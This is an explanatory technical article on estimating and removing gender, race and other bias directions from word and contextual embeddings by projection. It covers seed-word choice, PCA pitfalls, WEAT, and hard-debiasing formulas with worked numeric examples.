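# Removing bias from embeddings by projection: methods, ways they fail, and how to test them

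## Embeddings, bias directions and what counts as removal

Embeddings represent words as vectors, lists of numbers that a model learns from large collections of text. The numbers reflect how people use words, so they carry social associations along with meaning. For example, "nurse" tends to lie nearer to "she" than to "he". Projection methods try to remove such associations from existing vectors. An engineer estimates the direction along which the vectors differ by an attribute such as gender or race, then subtracts each vector's component in that direction. The method is appealing largely because it takes little computation and needs no retraining. How much bias it removes depends on what counts as removal, and the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) still describes debiasing as an open problem.

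### Words as vectors

An embedding is a vector that stands for a word, a token (a word or piece of a word in a model's vocabulary) or a longer text. The simplest way to build one for a word is to count the words that appear near it. Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near a given word in Wikipedia, which gives (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". Word2vec, the program behind much of the early research on bias, produces shorter and denser vectors. It trains a classifier to predict which words appear near each other, and keeps the classifier's weights as the embeddings. These vectors usually have between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and the individual numbers have no clear meaning.

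The dot product of two vectors multiplies them position by position and adds up the results:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

It is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions. It also favours long vectors, and frequent words tend to have long vectors, so researchers usually divide by the two lengths. That gives the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

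A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In the counting example, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine.

Word2vec gives each word one vector, whatever the sentence. Modern language models also start by looking up a fixed vector, called a token embedding, for each item of the input. But what a word refers to can depend on the rest of the sentence. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", changing "tired" to "wide" makes "it" refer to the road instead of the chicken. A transformer, the standard design for language models, accounts for context by mixing information from other tokens into each token's vector, layer after layer. The resulting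 context-dependent vectors are called hidden states. "Representation" covers both token embeddings and hidden states.

Changing a fixed word vector affects every use of the word, including uses where gender is part of the sentence's meaning. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticizes the early methods, arguing that one global transformation cannot separate a particular person's gender from a stereotype.

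Context does not reliably remove the stereotype either. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch version of BERT, a 2018 transformer model, and gave it short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). They measured where the profession's hidden state fell along a gender direction. Its position matched the gender in the sentence far more often for stereotypical pairings than for anti-stereotypical ones, and generic job titles leaned male even when the sentence was about a woman. This evidence comes from only one Dutch model and a set of short templates, but it shows that we can't assume a pronoun in the sentence will reliably correct the vector.

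### From a pair of words to a direction

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a vector that points from the subtracted word to the other. In many embeddings, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so a difference can represent a relation between words. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a candidate gender direction.

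Consider a two-dimensional example with the unit vectors she = (0.6, 0.8), he = (−0.6, 0.8) and nurse = (0.28, 0.96). The difference she − he is (1.2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction g = (1, 0). The component of "nurse" along g is the dot product nurse · g = 0.28. The cosine of "nurse" is 0.936 with "she" and 0.600 with "he". The gap of 0.336 comes entirely from the component along g (0.28 × 1.2), so setting that component to zero would close it.

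Schmidt's blog post *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015) applied this operation to a whole vocabulary, to explore what the language of teacher reviews would look like without gendered patterns. Schmidt trained 500-dimensional vectors on about 14 million reviews from a website where students rate their teachers, then removed every word's components along he − she and man − woman. Before the edit, "guy" was the 1,826th closest word to "she"; afterwards it was about the sixth. "Bubbly" and "ditzy" dropped out of the twenty nearest.

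Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, reached a similar idea independently and credited Schmidt's post. Their narrower goal was to remove gender from "nurse" while keeping it in "queen" and "father". They projected occupations from 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, trained on Google News, onto the she − he direction and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at one end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other. The positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and of 0.81 with the positions in GloVe, a different kind of embedding trained on web text. This suggests that the direction captures associations that people recognise and that do not depend on one training method, though with a correlation of only 0.51 the positions may also reflect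 much else.

A single word pair gives a noisy estimate of how an embedding encodes gender, since "man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten seed pairs, which are pairs of words that differ mainly in the attribute being studied. The result is called a bias direction, or a bias subspace if it has more than one dimension.

### Direct and indirect bias

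With a direction g in hand, one can ask how far words that ought to be neutral lean along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues define the direct bias of an embedding over a set N of neutral words as

DirectBias(c) = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over the words w in N

The absolute value keeps a female-leaning word and a male-leaning word from cancelling out. The exponent c sets the strictness. At c = 1 each word counts in proportion to its lean, and at c = 0 any lean counts as 1. For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, direct bias at c = 1 was 0.08, and Bolukbasi et al. took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so 0.08 is closer to chance than one might expect. The strong evidence comes from the particular words with the most extreme leans.

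The choice of N is a judgement about the application. Someone has to decide that "nurse" should be neutral and "waitress" need not be.

Direct bias concerns the relation of neutral words to gendered ones. Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", plausibly because both "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. Deleting "he", "she" and every other gendered word from the vocabulary would leave that closeness in place. To estimate gender's share in it, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each unit-length vector w into a part along g and a remainder w⊥, and compare similarity before and after dropping the gender part:

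β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ] / (w · v)

β is 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", 38% for "homemaker" and "softball", and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", as we would hope, since pitcher is a softball position. Two words that lean toward the same gender can be similar for legitimate reasons. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are also related in meaning.

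β has a blind spot that matters later on. It counts only what runs along g, so once an edit has zeroed that component in both words, β is zero by definition, however close the words remain. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, built their criticism of projection on this gap: most pairs of words keep nearly the same similarity after the edit, so words that shared a stereotype still sit together.

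### The Word Embedding Association Test

Another way to measure bias does without a direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces reaction times with cosines. It takes two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y (say, male and female first names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, career and family words). Each target word w gets a score for leaning towards A over B:

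s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic is the difference between the two target sets:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over X − Σ s(y, A, B) over Y

Dividing the difference in mean scores by the standard deviation of all the scores gives an effect size:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the same work, explains that using small sets of words reduces the noise from any single comparison, since most words have several meanings. The draft also notes that d cannot exceed 2.

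To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester pools X and Y, splits the pool into two halves in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is larger than the observed one. (One sentence in the 2017 paper describes permuting the attribute words, but its formula permutes the targets.) With eight names on each side there are 12,870 splits, which a computer can easily enumerate. With 25 words on each side there are more than 100 trillion, too many to enumerate. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues' code drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and calculated the p-value from the curve's tail.

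In GloVe vectors trained on a large web crawl, male names were more strongly associated with career words and female names with family words (d = 1.81, p ≈ 0.001). Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones (d = 1.50). Caliskan and colleagues and the earlier draft both warn against interpreting these numbers as in psychology, because the "subjects" are words. A small p-value shows that the chosen word lists separate cleanly, but it doesn't measure variation between people.

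They also found that the gender associations of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. This complicates the case for removal, because the gender association of "nurse" reflects both a stereotype and the real share of nurses who are women, and subtracting the gender component removes both.

### What "removed" can mean

Projection changes vectors after training and leaves the training procedure alone. Retraining changes how the vectors are learned. For example, Gonen and Goldberg describe a 2018 version of GloVe whose training objective was altered to push gender information into the last coordinate, so that users could drop that coordinate.

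Someone who claims that an edit has removed bias can mean that it achieved any of five aims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. In this list, a probe is a classifier trained on the vectors to test whether it can predict the attribute.

| Aim | Test |
|---|---|
| No component on one direction | Take the dot product of each neutral word with the direction; all should be zero |
| Equal distance to "he" and "she" | Compare each neutral word's distance to both members of a gendered pair, for every pair that matters |
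| Unreadable by linear probes | Train linear classifiers to predict the attribute; on fresh examples none should beat a guess that ignores the vector |
| Unreadable by any probe | Repeat with nonlinear classifiers of several kinds |
| No unfair difference in an application | Run the application and compare results or errors between groups |

A zero component is the easiest aim to meet, because the projection guarantees it. Checking it afterwards catches programming errors and little else.

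Equal distance sounds like a different demand, but for a single pair it is the same one. If "he" and "she" both have length 1, then

|w − he|² − |w − she|² = 2 w · (she − he)

and the left side is zero exactly when w has no component along she − he. The two aims come apart once the direction is a blend of several pairs, because the differences within pairs are not parallel in practice. A word can then have no component on the blended direction and still lie closer to "she" than to "he". The hard debiasing algorithm of Bolukbasi and colleagues has an extra step to even out chosen pairs for this reason. Even so, as Gonen and Goldberg object, "nurse" can be exactly as far from "he" as from "she" and still have "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" for neighbours.

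A linear probe can exploit such leftovers because it can weigh all the dimensions at once and find a direction that the seed pairs missed. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) therefore aims for vectors from which no linear classifier can predict the attribute more accurately than a rule based only on the proportions of the labels. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) sets a stricter condition based on loss, a penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions. Vectors are linearly guarded if no predictor of the form b + Wx achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. This condition can detect information that accuracy misses. For example, if 90% of the people in a dataset are men, a probe might raise its estimate that someone is a woman from 10% to 30% on good evidence and still predict "man" every time, which would lower its loss without changing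 its accuracy.

Linear guardedness is a property of a labelled collection of vectors and does not guarantee anything about individual words. A word's vector may keep a sizeable component along she − he, as long as the average component is the same in each group. Anyone who needs both linear guardedness and a small component for every word has to test for both.

Experiments can't fully establish that no probe can recover the bias from a set of vectors. When a probe fails, it shows only that this kind of classifier, with this much data, found nothing. A successful probe shows that the information is still there, so nonlinear probes are much better at refuting a claim of removal than at supporting it.

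Fairness in an application is the aim that most directly concerns the people affected, and no test on vectors can substitute for measuring it. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science doctoral students that returns two web pages, identical except that one student is named John and the other Mary. If the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, John's page ranks higher. The natural test is to swap the names and see whether the ranking changes.

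*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that when a linear classifier sorts guarded vectors into more than two classes, its outputs can leak a binary attribute that no linear probe could read from the vectors directly. With only two classes, the leak is bounded. Even if no probe of any kind could recover gender from the vectors, error rates could still differ between men and women, because vectors that carry no information about gender across a whole population can still carry some among nurses. Conversely, an application may not use gender even when it is perfectly readable from the vectors.

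## Estimating the direction to remove

A projection deletes only the direction that an engineer chooses, so a poor estimate leaves bias in the vectors and may remove unrelated meaning. Engineers usually estimate the direction from the principal components of differences between seed words, the difference between two group averages, or a trained classifier. The choice of method and words matters a good deal because real seed pairs don't all differ by exactly the same vector. If they did, the first two methods would both return that vector.

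### Three estimators

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each seed pair, such as "she" and "he", take the difference dᵢ = fᵢ − mᵢ between the female and the male word. The first component is the unit vector u that maximises

Σ (dᵢ · u)², summed over the pairs

The second component maximises the same sum among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. These components are the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ, and each eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is the share of variance its component explains.

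Pairing seed words cancels the meaning they share. For example, "mother" and "father" are both parents, so the difference between their vectors contains little about parenthood. PCA can also return several directions when one is not enough. However, pairing requires every seed word to have a natural partner.

The second estimator averages each group of words and subtracts one average from the other:

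v = (f̄ − m̄) / |f̄ − m̄|

This method needs neither pairs nor groups of equal size, as Rathore, Dev and colleagues note in *VERB* (2021), so it suits first names, which have no opposites. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), Dev and Phillips computed a direction from the ten most common unambiguous male names and the ten most common unambiguous female names in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Its dot product with the direction they got from gendered word pairs was 0.809. That is strong agreement for 300 dimensions, but the two directions are still 36 degrees apart, so removing one leaves about 59% of the other's length.

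The third estimator trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart and uses the normal vector of its boundary, the direction at right angles to it. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has a formula:

n ∝ Σ⁻¹ (f̄ − m̄)

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much words in the same group vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions where this variation is large. A classifier needs only labelled examples and often separates the groups better than the plain difference of means.

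But the direction that best separates two groups may not be the best one to remove. Suppose the group means differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each group is nine times as large along the first axis as along the second. LDA then returns a direction proportional to (1, 9). Removing it leaves a difference of about (0.88, −0.10) between the means, which is 62% as long as the original difference. Removing the difference-of-means direction, (1, 1), would make the means equal.

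Something like this may explain the results of *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, which compared all three kinds of direction on about 6,000 nouns each in Spanish and French. It tried to remove grammatical gender, the class that makes a noun masculine or feminine, from nouns for inanimate things. Removing the difference of means closed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, compared with 77% for an SVM and 44% for LDA. It also preserved 82% of the gap between occupation words such as *actor* and *actriz*, close to the SVM's 80% and LDA's 87%. These figures cover only one attribute in two closely related languages, but they make the difference of means, the simplest estimator, a sensible default when the seed words are not paired.

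### The ten gender pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked their ten seed pairs against words from American crowd workers. The workers supplied words they considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words they associated with gender stereotypes, such as "sewing". The researchers kept the 50 female and 50 male words of each kind that were suggested most often. They then classified each word by which member of a seed pair lay closer to it.

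| Pair | Agreement on definitional words | Agreement on stereotypical words |
|---|---|---|
| she – he | 92% | 89% |
| her – his | 84% | 87% |
| woman – man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary – John | 75% | 87% |
| herself – himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter – son | 93% | 91% |
| mother – father | 91% | 85% |
| gal – guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl – boy | 90% | 86% |
| female – male | 84% | 75% |

The pairs clearly capture something that people recognise as gender. But they sort stereotypes almost as well as definitions (an average of 86% for stereotypes and 88% for definitions), so the direction doesn't separate the association to remove from the meaning to keep. Hard debiasing therefore neutralises only a chosen list of words.

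Bolukbasi and colleagues ran PCA on the ten differences, each scaled to length 1, and found that one component explained most of the variance. As a control, they repeated the analysis on ten random vectors, averaging over 1,000 draws, and the variance explained declined only gradually from one component to the next. The sharp drop after the first gender component is therefore unlikely to be due to having so few vectors.

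### Subtracting the wrong mean

Standard PCA begins by subtracting the average from the data. This is a mistake when the data are seed-pair differences that all run from male to female, because their average is largely the direction the engineer wants to find.

For example, the differences (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) share a large first coordinate and differ slightly in the second. Without centring, the matrix Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ has 8 and 0.02 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first component is (1, 0), and it explains 99.8% of the variance. The mean of the two differences is (2, 0), so centring turns them into (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). The first component is now (0, 1), which is the wrong axis, but it explains 100% of the remaining variance, so explained variance alone doesn't reveal the error.

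The same thing happens in higher dimensions. Centring n differences subtracts n d̄d̄ᵀ from the matrix, where d̄ is their mean. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) points out that if the mean lies along the top component, centring removes that component and the second one takes its place.

The mistake is easy to make because common software, including the PCA class in the Python library scikit-learn, centres the data automatically. There are two simple remedies. One is to compute the singular value decomposition of the raw differences, as Dev and Phillips did. The other is to centre each pair on its own midpoint, which is what Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula does. Each pair then contributes both dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove that these vectors already average zero,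 so any further centring by the software changes nothing. (For directions in a language model's activations, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives each difference a random sign before PCA, which brings the mean close to zero if there are many pairs.)

A quick check is to compute the cosine between the first component and the mean difference. The cosine should be close to 1 or −1, since the sign of a component is arbitrary. A value near 0 suggests that the software has centred the differences, or that the pairs share no clear direction.

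### How many dimensions to remove

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, studied this choice on GloVe, Word2Vec and a third kind of fixed word vector, FastText. They ran PCA on gender-pair differences and then removed components from the vocabulary, first cumulatively and then one at a time. The first component held about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. (Their description assumes that the differences average zero across pairs. An engineer who enforces this by subtracting the mean will make the error above.)

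Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero, and removing more made little difference. WEAT scores changed irregularly, sometimes rising as more components were removed, and no single component accounted for them. Meanwhile, words kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours.

The sharp drop in direct bias is weak evidence, because projection guarantees a zero component along the direction it removes. The WEAT results are more informative because they don't depend on that direction. They suggest that associations between groups of words extend well beyond the first component, and that deleting the next few components doesn't reliably remove them.

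Explained variance isn't a reliable way to choose the number of dimensions either. Ten pairs can span at most ten dimensions, so the first ten components always explain 100% of the variance. A rule such as "keep enough components for 90%" would then depend mostly on how many pairs the engineer collected, and would include quirks of individual pairs in the estimate of gender.

Removing a larger subspace can still help. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, found that doing so left a weaker correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its neighbours. A reasonable procedure is to start with one dimension for a two-group attribute and add another only if it reduces measured bias on words not used in the estimate by enough to justify the lost neighbours.

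Vargas and Cotterell tested whether the bias lies along a curve that a linear subspace cannot capture. They used kernel PCA, which looks for components after mapping the vectors into a larger space where curved patterns can become straight. With five nonlinear kernels and combinations of them, they found no meaningful improvement over the linear method on WEAT, stereotyped professions or indirect bias. They conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias. I would be more cautious about inferring this from equal scores, because both methods learned from the same seed pairs and could miss the same associations.

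### Choice of seed words

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) measured how much the result depends on which word pair is used. For 320 professions in the Google News vectors, they computed the component along the difference between the words in each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs. "Surgeon" leaned male along she − he and female along woman − man. All ten pairs gave the same lean for only about a quarter of the professions. Fleiss' kappa across the pairs was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Capitalisation also mattered. For one of their measures, "gal" and "guy" agreed with "Gal" and "Guy" barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.03).

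Some of these reversals must come from professions that lie close to zero, where a tiny change flips the sign. But tiny changes can't explain all of them, because in 66% of cases, changing the pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary. This is a good reason to combine pairs, but weaker evidence about how stable the combined direction is.

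Even when pairs are combined, the result depends on who chose them. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work. Some sets contained the associations they were supposed to measure. One for domestic work included "mom", and one for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". Antoniak and Mimno also compared several published lists of female words with a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels, but very different results in vectors trained on reviews of history and biography.

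They also shuffled the partners within seed sets. For gender, the dominant first component disappeared. A little algebra shows why. Suppose that "woman" and "man" are p + g/2 and p − g/2, and that "mother" and "father" are q + g/2 and q − g/2. With the right partners, both differences equal g. Pairing "woman" with "father" and "mother" with "man" gives g + (p − q) and g − (p − q), and the PCA matrix becomes

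2ggᵀ + 2(p − q)(p − q)ᵀ

If p − q is longer than g and at right angles to it, the first component is now the contrast between adults in general and parents. The difference of means is still g, because changing the pairing doesn't change either group's average. So when the right pairing is unclear, the difference of means is the safer estimator.

For words about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffled pairs explained more variance than the intended ones. A high share of explained variance shows that the differences between paired words lie mostly along one direction, but that direction may represent the wrong concept.

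Similar seed sets cause another problem, because subtracting their averages leaves a short vector in which noise is relatively large. In random sets of nouns from Wikipedia text, Antoniak and Mimno found a correlation of −0.67 between the similarity of two sets and the variance explained by the first component. In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues rebuilt their experiments without the original code and confirmed most of the results. But the relationship with similarity was nearly absent or slightly positive in the book reviews, so it doesn't hold in every corpus.

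Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where seeds come from, comparing them with alternative sets and publishing the full lists. They also rank the whole vocabulary by cosine with the estimated direction and read the words at both ends. In their newspaper vectors, the gender direction had "herself", "ms" and "her" at one end and "his" and "himself" at the other, but "pitching", "baseball" and a baseball player's surname were also near the male end. This ranking is easy to produce and shows which other topics have influenced the estimate.

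### Several senses and word frequency

Like "man", "grandfather" has more than one sense. It can also mean to exempt something from a new rule, so grandmother − grandfather captures some of that legal meaning as well as gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of their gender direction. They speculate that this is due to phrases such as "male nurse", because writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Pronouns are more reliable seeds because they are frequent and have fewer other senses.

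A word's frequency affects its vector even when its meaning stays the same. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe on a corpus of a billion words, then retrained it after duplicating sentences that contained "boy". The length of boy − girl changed by 5.8%, but the length of man − woman by only 1.8%. The angles between boy − girl and the other gender differences also shifted noticeably. Duplicating sentences that contained "daughter" had a similar effect on that word's pair.

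*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) provides a stronger control by training vectors on text with its words shuffled. Shuffling destroys the contexts from which a model could learn a stereotype, yet the measured gender bias still depended on word frequency. When trained on ordinary text, both word2vec-style and GloVe vectors tended to make frequent words look male, and GloVe made rare words look female on average. Part of an apparent gender bias can therefore be an artefact of training. Anyone who trains their own vectors can repeat the shuffled run to see how large that part is.

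Wang and colleagues correct for word frequency by removing a direction related to it before they estimate the gender direction. They centre the vectors for the whole vocabulary and compute their principal components. Centring is harmless here because it is applied to word vectors, not seed-pair differences. They then delete one component at a time, apply hard debiasing, and measure how accurately a clustering algorithm separates the 500 most male-leaning words from the 500 most female-leaning ones. They remove the component whose deletion gives the lowest clustering accuracy. For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, this was the second component.

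This procedure picks the component whose removal most improves the clustering score, without measuring frequency. A good result on the same clustering test is therefore partly due to the selection, and other tests are needed to show whether the bias has fallen.

### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, *agua* ("water") is feminine and *mapa* ("map") is masculine, though neither has anything to do with women or men. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so embeddings pick up a noun's grammatical gender from the words around it. A direction estimated from *mujer* and *hombre* ("woman" and "man") therefore mixes social gender with grammatical gender.

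Grammatical gender can produce stronger associations than gender stereotypes do. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found WEAT effect sizes of 1.9 for grammatical gender in both German and Spanish. The association of men with careers and women with family had effect sizes of about 0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, neither statistically significant. Replacing every word in the training text with its dictionary form greatly reduced the grammatical effect, but this requires retraining the vectors.

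Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, separate the two after training. They estimate a first direction d by PCA on pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre*. For grammar they use LDA on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, because most nouns have no partner in the other class. The LDA model predicted a noun's class with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. The two directions had a cosine of 0.389, so they overlap without being the same. Zhou and colleagues then subtract the grammatical part:

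d_s = d − (d · d_g) d_g

Here d_g is the grammatical direction, scaled to length 1. The cosine between d and d_g is 0.389, so the subtraction removes about 15% of d's squared length. Along the remaining direction d_s, most inanimate Spanish nouns lay near zero, as they should. Feminine occupation words lay farther from zero than their masculine counterparts, which suggests that the masculine form is closer to the default in these vectors. Simply deleting d from every word would have damaged grammatical information and left this asymmetry unnoticed.

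For context-dependent vectors, the estimate also depends on the sentences around the nouns. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* recommends short fixed templates over sentences from Wikipedia, on the grounds that templates keep topics out of the estimate. But on its combined score for removing grammatical gender and preserving occupations, unweighted templates beat unweighted natural sentences in three of the six combinations of language and model and lost in the other three, so it makes sense to try both.

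### Attributes with more than two groups

One direction can capture the differences between three group averages only if the averages lie on a line. Suppose the averages are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of a triangle. Removing the first axis makes the first average coincide with the midpoint of the other two, but leaves those two as far apart as before. The differences between m group averages can span up to m − 1 dimensions, and making the averages equal requires removing all of those dimensions.

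Manzini and colleagues extend the PCA method to race and religion, where there are more than two groups. They replace each seed pair with a defining set that has one word for each group. They subtract each set's mean from its word vectors, pool the results from all sets, and keep the first k principal components, choosing k from the eigenvalues or a threshold. With two words per set, this reduces to Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. An engineer can also extend the other estimators to more than two groups, by subtracting the overall average from each group's average or by training one classifier per group against the rest.

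A subspace for several groups is harder to interpret than a gender direction. With two groups, each end of the axis corresponds to one group, so reading the most extreme words is a useful check. Manzini and colleagues point out that a subspace for more groups has no such ends. We can measure the size of a word's component in it, but we can't easily tell which group the word is more associated with. Their word lists also come from research on stereotypes in the United States and may not apply in other countries.

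Names can serve as seeds for race, for which few other words come in matching sets. Dev and Phillips used them to find directions for race, nationality and age, but names carry all three at once, which makes it hard to isolate one. One published pair of surname lists that Antoniak and Mimno tested had "harris" and "robinson" among both the Black and the white names. On their scale from 0 to 1 for how well a direction separates its own seed sets, that pair scored 0.05, compared with 0.91 for one pair of female and male lists. If a direction cannot separate its own seed words, there is no reason to expect that removing it will reduce racial bias.

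## Zeroing a direction in word vectors: hard and soft debiasing

Once an engineer has estimated a bias direction, removing it from a vector takes a single subtraction. Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this for every word that should be neutral. It then adjusts gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that neutral words are equally close to both. Soft debiasing, from the same paper, shrinks the gender component instead of deleting it. Both methods reduce bias along the chosen direction but do little about associations in other directions. After soft debiasing, a newly trained classifier may still be able to predict gender as well as before.

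### Neutralising

Hard debiasing starts with vectors of length 1, a bias direction g and a list of words to neutralise. For each word w on the list, it subtracts the component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

If the bias subspace has several dimensions, the method subtracts the component along each of them. It then rescales the resulting vectors. Otherwise, the most gendered words would have the shortest vectors, which would shrink their dot products with other words.

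Consider four invented vectors in which the first coordinate is the gender direction:

| Word | Original | After subtraction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.64) | (0, 0.684, 0.730) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.48, −0.6, 0.64) | (0, −0.6, 0.64) | (0, −0.684, 0.730) |

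The direct bias of these words is (0.6 + 0.48 + 0.6 + 0.48) / 4 = 0.54 before the edit and 0 afterwards. The edit also makes "nurse" and "receptionist" slightly more similar, raising their cosine from 0.979 to 0.985. The two groups move closer together as well. For example, the cosine of "nurse" and "engineer" rises from −0.539 to −0.28. But the second coordinate is still positive for both female-leaning words and negative for both male-leaning words, so it separates the groups perfectly.

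This happens because the second coordinate closely follows the first (their correlation across the four words is 0.997). In a real embedding, the second coordinate could represent any topic that writers associate more with one gender. The measure of indirect bias, β, would not reveal the problem either. It is −0.6% for "nurse" and "receptionist", which suggests that gender has nothing to do with their similarity.

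### Equalising

A neutralised word can still be closer to one member of a gendered pair than to the other. For example, if "female" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "male" is (0.28, 0.96, 0), the neutralised "nurse" is now closer to "male", with a cosine of 0.768, than to "female", with a cosine of 0.64. Equalising fixes this by making the two words identical except for their gender component.

For a pair of words, let μ be the average of their vectors, and let the subscript g mark the part of a vector that lies along g. The shared part is ν = μ − μ_g. Each word e in the pair then becomes

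e′ = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × (e_g − μ_g) / |e_g − μ_g|

In the example, ν is (0, 0.88, 0), and the square root is 0.475. "Female" becomes (0.475, 0.88, 0) and "male" becomes (−0.475, 0.88, 0). The neutralised "nurse" has a cosine of 0.704 with each.

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives short proofs that this always works. Since ν is perpendicular to g, the squared length of e′ is |ν|² + (1 − |ν|²) = 1. A neutralised word w has no component along g, so its dot product with either word of the pair is w · ν. Its squared distance to either word is therefore 2 − 2 w · ν.

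Subtracting μ_g centres the pair's gender components on zero. This step is needed because both words can lie on the same side of the gender direction, as "male" and "female" do in the Google News vectors. If the formula only rescaled their components, both would become +0.475 in the example, and the two words would have the same vector. Centring puts them on opposite sides, which preserves analogies such as "father is to male as mother is to female".

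Equalising averages away every non-gender difference between the two words, including legitimate ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example that a language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation". The formula also makes up for the lost length by enlarging the gender component. If two words differ so much that ν has a length of only 0.6, for example, their gender components become 0.8 and −0.8, however small their original gender difference was.

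Sets of three words need more than one bias direction. Dev and Phillips mention "latina", "latino" and "latinx" as a possible set. Along a single direction, a centred component can only point one of two ways, so at least two of the three words would become identical.

### Deciding which words to neutralise

There are far fewer gendered words than neutral ones, so it is easier to list the gendered words and neutralise the rest. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the dictionary database WordNet for definitions that contained words such as "female", "man" or "wife". They checked the results by hand and kept 218 of the 26,377 words in their main vocabulary. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral, as they did with "vest", although its definition mentions men. Some words have no correct classification because one vector covers several senses. Anyone can work as a nurse, for example, but "nursing"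 can also mean breastfeeding.

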